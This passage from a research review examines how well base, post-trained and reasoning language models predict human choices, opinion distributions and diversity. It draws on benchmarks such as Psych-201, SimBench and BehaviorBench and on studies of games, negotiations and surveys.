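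Changing the prompt made little difference. Base models still won about five times as often as post-trained ones when both received the same plain text, and also when both received the chat template. In bargaining and price negotiation, Shapira and colleagues also told the models to predict what a human would do, in case the post-trained ones had been choosing the best move instead. Base models won 105 of the 108 comparisons that used this instruction.

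The result was reversed in games that people played only once, where post-trained models won 57 comparisons to 14. They also won 62 to 28 on choices between two lotteries and 61 to 32 on the first round of the bargaining games, but lost the later rounds 82 to 4. Shapira and colleagues infer that post-training moves a model's predictions towards behaviour that people approve of or that textbooks recommend. This makes the predictions more accurate while people act that way, but less accurate once they retaliate, bluff or hold a grudge. Post-training probably doesn't simply damage a model's general abilities, because that would have lowered its scores in all of these tests.

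These reversals seem to conflict with the finding that post-training makes predictions worse in every domain of Psych-201. Both collections even draw on the same study of one-shot games. Different scoring may explain some of the conflict. If a model's probabilities are all too extreme by the same factor, its correlation with human choices doesn't change, but its negative log-likelihood gets worse. A post-trained model could therefore be better at judging which games lead more people to cooperate and still score worse on Psych-201 because it is overconfident. By the same reasoning, the base models' large lead in the longer games is hard to explain by overconfidence alone. Scoring also matters for group answers, where SimBench showed a net gain from instruction tuning.

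Shapira and colleagues also tested only open models. In most of their games, the human participants played against a language model without being told, and people might behave differently when playing one another.

### Telling people apart

Predicting people in general is easier than predicting how one person differs from the next. Binz and colleagues tried to improve the models' predictions by putting a short interview before each transcript, with the participant's age, gender, nationality and education, and any clinical diagnosis or questionnaire scores on record. These persona prompts made almost no difference, with effects ranging from d = −0.02 (slightly worse) for an instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters to d = 0.02 (slightly better) for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion. The result was the same in experiments on child and adolescent development, where age is known to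 affect behaviour.

Binz and colleagues see this as a challenge to using persona prompts to model individuals. But by the middle of a session, a transcript already contains dozens of the person's own choices, so knowing their age may add little. Someone simulating a survey usually has no such history, so personas could still be useful there.

Variation in a model's answers may be noise. A model that answered the education question at random, in the same proportions as the public, would often contradict itself if asked twice, whereas most people with an opinion would give the same answer again. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) presents a test that separates real differences between people from this noise.

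Murthy and colleagues used an experiment in which people twice picked the colour they most associated with each of 199 words, from "chalk" to "obligation". A person's two choices for a word were generally closer together than the choices of different people, a sign that people hold different associations. The researchers score a population by the size of the gap between the variation within each person's choices and the variation between people. The human participants scored 15.82.

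The researchers then had ten open models, each with 7 billion parameters, play the role of 150 participants each. They grouped the models into five pairs. In each pair, only one model had gone through preference training, either RLHF or a variant in which another model supplies the ratings. Most of the models without preference training had already been trained to follow instructions. The only base model, Llama 2, produced too many invalid answers to be usable. The results therefore mainly show the effect of preference training, whereas Psych-201 measures the effect of post-training as a whole.

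No model came close to the human score. Preference training lowered the score by 0.495 on average. This effect was statistically clear but only about 3% of the human score, so most of the shortfall must have another cause. Gemma did not show this decline when the researchers varied the sampling temperature.

In a second task, participants decided which of two things was more similar to a third, such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Murthy and colleagues used a clustering method to estimate the probability that a population holds more than one concept of the same thing. Among people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for American politicians. Preference training lowered the models' probability by 0.079 on average, a proportionally larger effect than on colours. A few of the models without preference training reached the human level. But unlike people, the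 models generally showed no more diversity about politicians than about animals.

Any two simulated participants in this task gave the same answer about as often as two people would, or less often. But their disagreements didn't divide them into groups with different concepts, as people's disagreements did. A researcher who looked only at the rate of agreement could have mistaken their disagreement for human diversity.

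Murthy and colleagues simulated different participants by adding personas, unrelated Wikipedia sentences, or scrambled versions of those sentences to the prompt, or by raising the temperature. Changing the prompt increased diversity more than raising the temperature did. But the unrelated and scrambled sentences increased it more than the personas did, which suggests that the models were responding more to the disruption of the prompt than to the description of a person. The study used small models from 2023 and 2024 and human data from American research, so the size of the gap and the effect of personas may not hold for current systems.

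### Several views in one answer

In the best-known defence of post-training, *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argued that aligned models' answers vary less from one to the next, but that each answer makes up for this by containing more variety. They asked the base and chat versions of Llama 2 434 short questions on controversial topics and 50 open-ended ones, and drew five answers to each.

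The chat model's answers were more alike than the base model's. On the controversial questions, the average overlap in vocabulary between two answers was 0.17 for the base model and 0.36 for the chat model, on a scale where 1 means the same set of words. The chat model's answers were also longer, averaging 412 words compared with 37, and longer texts might share more words by chance. Length can't be the whole reason, though, because GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers averaged 98 words and overlapped more, at 0.45.

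Lake and colleagues then had GPT-4 sort the answers into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". The base model mostly answered yes or no, while the chat model presented both sides much more often. On the open-ended questions, most of the content that appeared only in the base model's answers came from answers that GPT-4 rated unhelpful, such as a fragment of computer data. Lake and colleagues concluded that the loss of variety came largely from filtering out poor answers, combined with a tendency to gather several answers into one.

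This reply defends assistants fairly well. Someone who asks a single question about a disputed topic gets more from one answer that covers both sides than from a one-sided answer chosen at random, and doesn't care whether a second answer would be different. But accepting this reply means giving up the claim that aligned models can stand in for a population, and Lake and colleagues acknowledge that distributional pluralism falls. Survey respondents have to choose an option, and a simulated election produces no votes if every simulated voter just describes both sides.

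Lake and colleagues also checked whether the chat model kept what the base model produced, without comparing either model's answers with people's views. They acknowledge that this check would miss views absent from the base model. Wu and Bodhwani argue that a test of Overton pluralism needs a reference set of views that people hold, and that researchers should check automated judges against human ones, especially on perspectives the automated judge may not know well. GPT-4 judged both stance and helpfulness in Lake and colleagues' study, so it could have rated a useful answer from an unfamiliar viewpoint as unhelpful.

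Later work supports the quality-control explanation only in part. Karouzos and colleagues tested it on Olmo 3, using six tasks with checkable answers. They measured the variety of each model's answers, threw out the wrong ones and measured again. If post-training had only removed mistakes, the difference in variety between base and post-trained models should have disappeared. But 83% of the difference remained on a test of following precise instructions, and 38% remained on a set of programming problems. These results can't show whether the explanation holds for opinions, where there are no wrong answers to throw out.

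The lack of contradiction among Olmo 3 Instruct's answers on contested topics could also mean either that each answer set out both sides or that they all took the same side.

*POW* (2025) gives more reason to doubt that assistants cover the full range of political views. It mapped the positions that models would argue for, and found that most would not or could not defend left- or right-wing authoritarian positions, or views that combine free-market economics with social liberalism. The range widened with successive versions of Llama, from 2 to 4. This is a comparison between finished assistants, so it doesn't show what their base models could have argued.

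Newer benchmarks take their reference views from people. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes PluralEval, which extracts opinions from real crowd discussions and checks which of them a model's answer expresses. OvertonBench has 60 questions, with opinions that users wrote in their own words, and scores an answer by the share of opinion groups it represents. To judge representation, the original version estimates whether a user would feel that the whole answer reflects their own view. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) changed the instructions to the judge so that an answer only has to include the user's view among others. The "both" answers that Lake and colleagues found in Llama 2 would score well by the second standard, but someone with a firm opinion might not feel represented by an answer that gives half its space to the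 other side.

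## Do more capable models predict group opinion better?

Predicting how a group will divide takes knowledge about the group. Someone estimating the answers to the education question would want to know what each party's voters think of public schools, how much Americans worry about the national debt, and how people tend to use a four-point scale. A model can have this knowledge even if its own answers never vary, just as a pollster with a firm opinion about education spending can still know how others are likely to answer.

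More capable models have usually absorbed more knowledge of what groups of people think, and this knowledge need not come from published surveys. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) points out that literature, journalism, personal essays and online discussions are full of clues about which lives people envy or pity. If models pick up these clues, more capable ones should be better at stating how a group would answer.

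### SimBench

The broadest test of this idea is SimBench (Hu et al., ICLR 2026), which combines 20 datasets of multiple-choice questions, including opinion surveys, personality questionnaires, moral dilemmas, choices between lotteries, factual questions and ratings of jokes. The participants come from more than 130 countries. One part of the benchmark has 7,167 test cases about how all of a dataset's participants answered, and another has 6,343 about narrower groups, such as people aged 30 to 49.

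Each prompt describes the group and gives the question. Instruction-tuned models must state what percentage of the group would choose each option. For base models, the prompt breaks off just before the answer, and Hu and colleagues read the probabilities that the model gives to the option letters. They then convert total variation distance into a score:

S = 100 × (1 − TV(P, Q) / TV(P, U))

P is the people's response distribution, Q is the model's, and U gives every option an equal share. A perfect match scores 100 and a uniform guess scores 0. On the education question, a model that swapped the two largest shares would score about 48, and one that always answered "top priority" would score −22. In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by the uniform guess's average distance over the whole dataset, because the uniform guess has zero distance on any question where people divide evenly.

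Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest of the 45 models, at 40.8, which means its error was about 60% of a uniform guess's. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 each scored about 34.5. Most models scored below 20, and ten did worse than the uniform guess.

Scores rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). Hu and colleagues report this trend for both base and instruction-tuned models, but in their results, scores rose much more steeply for the tuned ones.

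| Model and parameters | Base model's score | Instruction-tuned model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 8.8 | −12.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 8.8 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 11.9 | 20.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 12.3 | 23.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 13.3 | 27.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 4.1 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 1.2 | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | not tested | 28.4 |

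The tuned Qwen models gained almost 40 points between 3 and 72 billion parameters, while the base models gained fewer than five. Small tuned models did worse than their base versions, probably because the instruction to state sensible percentages for a described group is hard to follow. The gains shrank at larger sizes, with tuned Qwen adding about four points from 32 to 72 billion parameters. The tuned Gemma 3 models with 12 and 27 billion parameters scored the same within the margin of error.

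Hu and colleagues compared eight models' SimBench scores with their results on five other tests to see which abilities go with good predictions. The correlation was 0.94 with MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions from many academic subjects, and 0.86 with GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It was 0.79 with a test of following instructions, 0.71 with users' ratings of chatbots, and 0.48 with competition mathematics. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that simulating people depends more on broad knowledge and reasoning than on a narrow skill such as advanced mathematics.

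That is plausible, but eight models are too few to establish it. The rough 95% interval for the correlation is −0.34 to 0.88 with mathematics and 0.69 to 0.99 with MMLU-Pro, so the two overlap. Large, recent models also tend to do well on most tests, so it is hard to tell which ability matters. These figures are no reason to expect mathematical training to improve predictions of opinion, but they don't show that it makes them worse.

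Letting models reason more made almost no difference to their scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.8 to 39.5 when it had a budget for written reasoning, while OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 27.8 to 29.0 when it reasoned for longer. Asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step lowered its score by 1.4 points, and the same prompt raised DeepSeek-V3's by 0.3. These comparisons vary how much a model reasons, so they don't measure the effect of training a model to reason.

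### Questions that unite people and questions that divide them

Instruction tuning helped more when people agreed more. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their tuned versions. They sorted the questions by the entropy of people's answers, divided by its maximum to give a scale from 0 to 1, and averaged the change in score at each level. Tuning raised scores by as much as 40 points where nearly everyone gave the same answer. The gain shrank steadily as answers became more evenly spread and reached zero at an entropy of about 0.8, above which tuning lowered scores. The education question is just below that point, with an entropy of 0.74.

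The correlation between entropy and the gain from tuning was −0.94, a nearly linear relationship. But each data point averages many questions, so the correlation is a weak guide to any one question. In Hu and colleagues' regression on individual questions, entropy, model and dataset together explained only 17% of the variation in error.

Base models would also produce this pattern if they spread their answers roughly evenly across the options. Because the score divides by a dataset average, a model that gave every option an equal share would score near 100 on questions that split people evenly and below zero on questions where they agree. The ordinary base models scored between −16 and 16 overall, so on average they were close to a uniform guess. Some of their advantage on divisive questions may come from spreading their answers this way, which requires no knowledge of which groups disagree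 or why.

Hu and colleagues estimate that lower entropy reduced the tuned models' performance by 1.74 points. They base this on two regressions. In one, tuning reduced the entropy of a model's predictions by 0.11. In the other, each additional unit of entropy was associated with a gain of 15.6 points. Tuning also had a direct benefit of 6.46 points, so the net gain was 4.72 points.

This calculation is valid only if entropy affects accuracy, but nobody changed a model's entropy while keeping everything else the same. Averaging also hides the loss on divisive questions, which matter most to someone studying disagreement.

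### Jokes, manipulation and religion

Scores varied far more between subjects than between the leading models. Hu and colleagues give separate results for the five best models on each dataset. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 67 on Pew's American surveys and 48 on Afrobarometer, a survey of African countries, but only 20 on its Latin American counterpart. On three datasets, all five models did worse than a uniform guess:

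- On ratings of jokes by users of the Jester website, the scores ranged from −25 to −8.
- On a questionnaire about Machiavellian traits, such as a willingness to manipulate others, they ranged from −33 to −9.
- On the Moral Machine's dilemmas, which ask whom a vehicle should spare, they ranged from −57 to −11.

Hu and colleagues suggest that alignment training may stop models from simulating people whose attitudes go against accepted norms. This could explain the poor results on the Machiavellian questionnaire, but it is a less obvious explanation for those on the jokes, where a model has to predict the taste of people described only as users of a joke website. Hu and colleagues also list conspiracy beliefs among the worst failures, although the five models scored between 16 and 33 on those questions.

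Moral questions don't always produce low scores either. The same models scored between 44 and 71 on three classic trolley problems, in which a bystander can save several people by sacrificing one. These problems are famous, so the models' training data may include a lot about how people answer them.

Scores for choices between lotteries were low, ranging from −18 to 16, partly because each question has only about 17 human responses. A random sample of 17 people from an evenly divided population would miss the true split by about ten percentage points on average, so even a model that predicted the true split exactly would not get a perfect score.

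Models also did worse when the prompt described a narrower group. On the same questions, scores were 9.9 points lower for groups defined by how religious they were than for the whole population, 5.0 lower for political groups and 4.8 lower for members of particular religions. They fell by only 1.5 points for age groups and 1.2 for men and women. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differed most, so the usual loss is probably smaller. Still, researchers would most want separate predictions in these cases, and a model that predicts the national split well may not predict how devout people and non-believers differ.

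### Newer models and sampled answers

SimBench's models date from spring 2025 or earlier. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including newer ones such as Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It used economic games and a personality questionnaire to score predictions of both individuals and populations. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 stood out on the leaderboards, which supports the view that more capable models predict better. But general-purpose models tended to underestimate the diversity of people's answers. They predicted the population's average more accurately than models trained on behavioural data did, although they preserved less of the spread.

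The method makes this result likely. Huang and colleagues collect predictions for individuals and pool them into a population. If Y is a person's answer and X is what the model knows about that person, the variance of all the answers has two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)]

People's answers vary both between groups with different recorded characteristics and among people whose recorded characteristics are identical. A model that always gives the average answer for people like the respondent reproduces only the first kind of variation, however accurate those averages are. To match the population as well, it would have to add the right amount of variation among people with the same characteristics, which would make its predictions of individuals somewhat less accurate.

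Simulated experiments give a more direct reason to doubt that capability is enough. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) tests Chiron, a model adapted to predict behaviour, on 15 studies that were not in its training data. The comparison includes three frontier models, one of them Claude Opus 5.5, and the unadapted 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model.

The frontier models distorted the results more than Qwen3.6 did. Their average error in effect size, measured by Cohen's d, ranged from 1.25 to 3.90, compared with 0.80 for Qwen3.6. The frontier models also had larger errors in their response distributions, and in one study their answers did not vary within an experimental condition.

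Low variation alone exaggerates effects, because Cohen's d divides the difference between group averages by the standard deviation. If simulated participants' answers have half the standard deviation of real participants' answers, a correct difference in averages produces a d twice as large as it should be. The comparison shows that a stronger model isn't a safe choice for simulating participants. But it comes from Chiron's own developers and covers only four general-purpose models, so it can't establish that sampled answers get worse as capability rises.

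Models show the same weakness on surveys. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reports that all nine models it tested left out answer categories that people used in the European Social Survey. It also warns against treating consistent answers as a sign of quality, since people's answers change when a question is repeated or reworded.

Asking models differently can recover much of the missing spread. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) asked models either for single answers or for a group's whole distribution of answers, and measured error with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical.

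| Survey | Error when models give single answers | Error when models state a distribution |
|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey (United States) | 0.056–0.090 | 0.011–0.023 |
| World Values Survey (international) | 0.23–0.38 | about 0.037–0.046 |

The World Values Survey figures for stated distributions cover only models that produced valid output. Together with the earlier GPT-4o results, they are strong evidence that models often contain more information about disagreement than their sampled answers show. Jang and colleagues trace the problem to the token probabilities themselves and link it to post-training for instruction following.

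A stated distribution is enough to forecast a poll. It is less useful for simulating people who react to one another, because each simulated person needs their own answer. A researcher could draw those answers at random from the stated percentages, but separate percentages for two questions don't show which answers tend to go together in the same person.

### GPT-5.4 and the choice between lives

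Abdel Haq and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, a recent model, on values that people may find hard to put into numbers. They used 28 life stories about a person's work, relationships, income and death, varying details such as income and age at death. About 2,900 Americans read pairs of these stories and chose the life they would prefer for themselves. The researchers told GPT-5.4 to answer as an adult American and gave it the same pairs. The human results were still unpublished, so the model could not have memorised them.

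GPT-5.4 predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61% of the time (a correlation of 0.22). GPT-5.4 agreed with a person about 66% of the time (0.33), or about 68% (0.36) when it reasoned first.

A model that always chooses the majority's favourite predicts group opinion better than a randomly chosen person's answer does, even if the model doesn't represent disagreement. Abdel Haq and colleagues therefore worked out how much of the gap between the model and an individual comes from noise, differences in taste and the model's knowledge.

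The researchers began with people who saw the same pair again four weeks later. The correlation between a person's two choices was 0.489. If people choose at random a fraction ν of the time and otherwise follow a fixed preference, this correlation equals (1 − ν)², so ν is about 0.30. Different people agree with each other less often than one person agrees with themselves, and the researchers attribute the extra disagreement to taste. Under their assumptions about how support varies between pairs, on average 80% of people truly prefer one life and 20% prefer the other.

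Next, Abdel Haq and colleagues calculated that a model that always correctly inferred the majority's true preference, but was as inconsistent as GPT-5.4, would have a correlation of about 0.38 with people's choices. GPT-5.4's actual correlation was 86% of this ceiling. When it reasoned first, the ceiling was slightly higher, and its correlation was 92% of it. They interpret these percentages as how often the model correctly infers the majority's preference, assuming it guesses the rest of the time. The standard errors are about 12 percentage points, so the data are also compatible with a model that always infers it correctly.

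This is good evidence that GPT-5.4 knows what most Americans prefer. Abdel Haq and colleagues say that it doesn't test how much those preferences vary, but their figures allow a rough check. When GPT-5.4 received the same pair twice, it chose the same life about 92% of the time, or 94% with reasoning. If a researcher simulated a population by calling the model repeatedly, two of its members would disagree on about 8% of pairs, compared with 39% for two real people.

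Details about the respondents changed the model's choices without making them much more accurate. In one version, the prompt gave the person's age, gender, marital status and number of children, plus their answers to eight questions about topics such as risk, money and long life. The correlation between the model's choices and that person's choices rose from 0.33 to 0.36 without reasoning, but fell from 0.36 to 0.33 with it. The variation these details added to the model's choices was mostly unrelated to the differences between the people it was supposed to represent.

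Reasoning made GPT-5.4 better at predicting which life most people prefer, but worse at estimating how they trade off income against a longer life. When it answered directly, its answers valued a longer life, relative to income, 44% more highly than people's did. When it reasoned, the gap was 126%. Only the second gap was too large to be explained by sampling error.

The study gives limited support to the claim that newer models are better. The smallest model, GPT-4o mini, had the lowest correlation with people, at 0.26. But GPT-4.1 matched GPT-5.4 when GPT-5.4 answered directly, and o3, a reasoning model from 2025, matched it when it reasoned first. A model that always chose the majority's favourite would reach only about 0.41, so this test leaves little room for newer models to show improvement.

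### Why SimBench and Psych-201 seem to disagree

Instruction tuning improved the average score in SimBench, but post-training made predictions worse in almost every comparison on Psych-201. Binz and colleagues found that the base version of Qwen2.5-72B predicted people better than any other model they tested, but in SimBench it scored 13, while the tuned version scored 28.

Both tests take a base model's answers from its token probabilities. For post-trained models, Psych-201 still scores the probability of each person's response, whereas SimBench prompts the model to output percentages for a group.

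Hu and colleagues' comparison of the two methods suggests that this explains the opposite results. When they also read token probabilities from tuned models, many of those models scored far below zero, while base models did reasonably well. Post-training would therefore have looked harmful in SimBench too if they had used token probabilities throughout. Grief-Albert and colleagues' results on estimation and emulation fit this explanation.

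The choice of tasks probably adds to the difference. SimBench includes only self-contained questions with no earlier rounds, while many Psych-201 sessions are a long series of choices. Asking for percentages can't explain the reversal that Shapira and colleagues found between one-shot and longer games, because they used the models' probabilities in both.

It is also unclear whether asking post-trained models to state percentages would fix their predictions on Psych-201. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) notes that token probabilities after tuning are often much more concentrated than real opinion, but the lower accuracy of post-trained models on Psych-201 shows that this isn't the only problem.

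The models might still have stated the right answer if asked. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) measures how much models' stated distributions and token probabilities disagree about the most likely answer for the same group and question. To find out whether the two disagree in behavioural experiments, researchers would have to ask post-trained models for percentages at each step of the Psych-201 transcripts.

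The widening gap between generations of Qwen is also unexplained. SimBench tested only Qwen2.5, so it can't show whether later tuned versions became better at stating how people's choices are split while the models' token probabilities moved further from those choices.

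## Does training models to reason make simulated people too rational?

Developers train reasoning models to find correct answers, but people in economic experiments often don't make the best move. As a model gets better at finding that move, it may get worse at predicting what people do.

The 11–20 game in *General Social Agents* (2025) illustrates the problem. Two players each request a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive that amount, plus a bonus of 20 if they request exactly one shekel less than the other player. Someone who ignores the bonus requests 20. Someone who expects the other player to request 20 requests 19 to get 39 in total, and someone who expects 19 requests 18. People stop at different points in this chain, so their requests vary. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, argues that a faithful simulated participant has to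 reproduce this spread of reasoning depths. A model that always thinks the same number of steps ahead would make the same request every time.

People also make the choice that economic theory prescribes less often when a game is more complex. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models with people on 144 games in which two players have two options each. The correlation between a game's complexity and how often the prescribed choice was made was −0.44 for people and −0.40 to −0.42 for ordinary models. For GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, it was only −0.18, because GPT-OSS made the prescribed choice nearly all the time. A researcher who used GPT-OSS to study how difficulty affects people would miss much of the effect. But this is only one reasoning model, and it differs from the other models in more ways than its reasoning.

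Better reasoning can also bring a model closer to people, up to a point. In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked people and models to predict the outcomes of 121 board games, most of them new variants of noughts and crosses. About 20 people judged each game before playing it. For 78 of the games, the researchers could estimate the result of optimal play. People's average predictions explained 62% of the variation in those results. The figure was 38% for GPT-4 when it reasoned step by step, 50% for o1, 71% for o3 and 82% for GPT-5.

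From GPT-4 to o3, OpenAI's models became more accurate and closer to people's judgements. GPT-5 was more accurate than o3 but further from people's judgements. One would expect this if reasoning first corrects mistakes that people don't make, and then starts to correct those that they do.

However, reasoning models don't play every game well. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) tested six models on Rock-Paper-Scissors and the Prisoner's Dilemma. It reports that they could solve games with a clear analytical solution but struggled when they had to infer what the other player was thinking.

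### Negotiations that don't reach agreement

Andric (2026) tested this concern in simulated negotiations. The first version of the paper, *When Reasoning Models Hurt Behavioral Simulation*, argued that reasoning can turn models into "better solvers and worse simulators". A later revision, retitled *Diversity Without Fidelity*, added more controls and reached a different conclusion about the role of reasoning.

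In each simulation, five agents represent institutions with their own objectives and constraints. Two scenarios concern limits on financial trading, and the opponents of the limits are divided in one and united in the other. The third concerns emergency electricity cuts. The agents share 15 turns. On each turn, an agent can support the current proposal, oppose it, concede, make a counterproposal or leave. If they don't agree in time, an authority decides for them.

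Andric ran Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Preview, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 with built-in reasoning on and off, and GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning mode. In another condition, reasoning was off but each agent kept a private record of both sides' concessions, the state of the talks, its view of its opponents and the open issues. Each model played each scenario 15 times per condition.

| Condition | Runs that ended in agreement |
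|---|---|
| Reasoning off, no ledger | 1 of 180 |
| Reasoning on, no ledger | 0 of 135 |
| Reasoning off, with ledger | 141 of 180 |

Turning reasoning on made almost no difference to the outcomes, but it changed how some models negotiated. In the first trading scenario, the share of DeepSeek's runs in which an agent resisted and later softened rose from 13% without reasoning to 67% with it. GPT-5.2 was completely rigid when it reasoned, with its agents making a counterproposal on every turn of all 45 runs.

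DeepSeek showed "diversity without fidelity" in the electricity scenario. With reasoning on, agents softened their positions in 93% of runs, and they built partial coalitions and traded exemptions. All 15 runs followed different sequences of actions, and actions within a run were about as varied as with the ledger. Yet none of the runs ended in agreement, a problem that a researcher checking only whether the runs differed would have missed. In every run, an agent was still rejecting a core demand in the last few turns, most often the utilities' demand to recover their costs.

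The scenarios did allow agreement. Andric also ran simple scripted agents. Those that became more likely to concede as time ran out reached agreement in 14 of 15 runs. Agents that always made counterproposals never did, and neither did agents that waited for someone else to concede first.

But these results don't show that reasoning made the simulated negotiators too rational, because they failed to agree just as reliably without it. In the first trading scenario, DeepSeek reached agreement in 12 of 15 runs when it had both the ledger and reasoning, so reasoning doesn't prevent a deal. Andric also assumed, but did not measure, that the reasoning models were better strategists. No people played these negotiations, so nobody knows how often they would have agreed. Andric also rejects the ledger as a realistic simulation, because it produced compromise far more often than records of real negotiations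 suggest.

### Reasoning training and reasoning time

Andric varied how much the models reasoned before they answered, not how developers trained them. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 have both had reasoning training, and any effects it had on their behaviour could remain when a user turns reasoning off. GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model, provides a rough check. Without the ledger, it reached agreement in only one of 45 runs, so reasoning training isn't necessary for this failure.

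Karouzos and colleagues most clearly separated the effect of training from the effect of reasoning before an answer. Across 15 tasks, Olmo 3 Think kept on average 38% of the base model's variety in meaning and the ordinary assistant kept 34%, while versions trained only by reinforcement learning kept 93%. Turning off Think's written reasoning restored almost none of the lost variety, as on the contested topics, although it made the model much less accurate at mathematics. The loss therefore comes from training rather than from the reasoning itself. These figures don't measure how closely the models' answers resemble people's.

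Tests against human data rarely separate the two effects. SimBench varied only reasoning time and found almost no difference. On Psych-201, reasoning models had a slightly larger loss, but this may come from other parts of their training. The comparison between GPT-4, o3 and GPT-5 on board games can't isolate either effect because the models differ in many ways.

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) found a case where more reasoning time made models more like people. In the experiment, players see four buttons, one of which shows red 90% of the time and the others half the time. They try buttons for between 2 and 15 rounds and then name the biased one. People succeeded in about 61% of games, not far below the 67.8% a perfect player would achieve.

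The researchers ran eight models at low and high reasoning effort. They split each model's shortfall from perfect play into two parts, one from choosing uninformative buttons and one from drawing the wrong conclusion from the results. High effort reduced the loss from wrong conclusions by 10.9 percentage points, and several models then matched or beat people at drawing conclusions. It reduced the loss from uninformative buttons by only 3.0 points, and every model remained worse than people at choosing buttons. Guiomar and colleagues also fitted a model of how players remember and use evidence, and found that reasoning moved the language models towards the human pattern.

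People do well at this task, so a model has to reason well to resemble them. But the board games suggest that better reasoning makes a model less human once it is more accurate than people. So whether reasoning helps a simulation depends on how well the simulated people would do at the task.

### Beliefs, which can be wrong, and preferences, which can't

If reasoning pulls models towards correct answers, simulated people should be least realistic on questions that have a correct answer. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models from 2023 and 2024, none of them a reasoning model, on questions with and without a correct answer. Ten of the questions were about beliefs, such as whether a run of one outcome makes the other more likely, and have answers that follow from probability theory. Six were about preferences, such as how much risk to take.

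One preference question comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. People imagine they have received $1,000 and choose between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000 or nothing. Most take the $500. They then imagine they have received $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. This time, most gamble. Yet both choices are between ending up with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending up with $1,000 or $2,000.

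Economists call the majority's pair of answers irrational because under the standard theory, expected utility, only final wealth matters. Bini and colleagues count a model's answer as human-like if it departs from the theory the way most people's answers do. They asked each model every question 100 times. The table shows on how many questions more than half of a model's answers fell into the named category.

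| Model | Human-like on preferences, out of 6 | Rational on beliefs, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

As models improved, their answers to preference questions became more human-like, while their answers to belief questions became more rational. Claude 2 gave human-like answers to only one preference question, compared with four for the newer Claude 3 Opus. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave rational answers to two belief questions, compared with all ten for Gemini 1.5 Pro. This pattern didn't fully hold in a separate forecasting task. The large models predicted the next value of a random series almost rationally, but when they looked five steps ahead, they overestimated how long its movements would last, as people do.

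This is evidence against the idea that more capable models become more rational about everything. It is weaker evidence against the idea that post-training makes models less human-like in general, because Bini and colleagues compared only finished models, not base models. A newer assistant can be more human-like than an older one but less human-like than its own base model. Their measure also doesn't account for disagreement among people, since a model that always gives the majority's answer gets a perfect score for human-likeness. As with the trolley problems, the models' training data may include how people answer these famous questions.

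Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback makes models' preferences more human-like, while more data and computing power make their beliefs more accurate. They did not test either explanation.

### What happens to differences between people

A similar division appears when models play people from different backgrounds. In *Two-Faced Social Agents*, Suresh (2025) had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash play 15 students. Each student's profile included their parents' income, education and jobs, and how the student had prepared for tests. The models answered 28 mathematics questions from the SAT, an American university admissions test, and 16 questions about preferences.

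On the mathematics, GPT-5 and Gemini answered every question correctly for every simulated student, so the differences between rich and poor disappeared. In real SAT results richer students do better, but Claude's simulated students from poorer backgrounds scored 95% and those from richer backgrounds 91%. That gap was about one question in 28 and not statistically significant, but Suresh found a significant gap in the same direction when repeating the test on Claude with 45 students and 54 questions. Suresh suspects that training to avoid stereotypes caused the reversal, but the study can't confirm this.

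Background hardly affected how the models explained their solutions either. It accounted for 0.04% of the variation in GPT-5's written reasoning and 0.43% in Claude's.

On preferences, by contrast, all three models gave different answers for richer and poorer students. The differences averaged between 0.52 and 0.58 on a scale where Suresh counts 0.5 as large. They were clear for attitudes to risk, patience, choice of college, career priorities, spending a windfall and buying a car. None of the models showed a significant difference on eight other topics, including student loans, retirement planning, health insurance and whether to rent or buy a home. In a larger test with 45 students, Claude showed differences on student loans, emergency savings and willingness to move, so the first test was probably too small to detect some differences.

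The remaining differences in preferences could be accurate or could exaggerate stereotypes, because Suresh compared the models with real students only on the SAT. The study didn't vary reasoning training or reasoning time, so it can't show that either one removed the differences in mathematics.

### Asking for ordinary human play

The evidence so far gives little support to the objection that these models answer too well because nobody has told them to answer like ordinary people.

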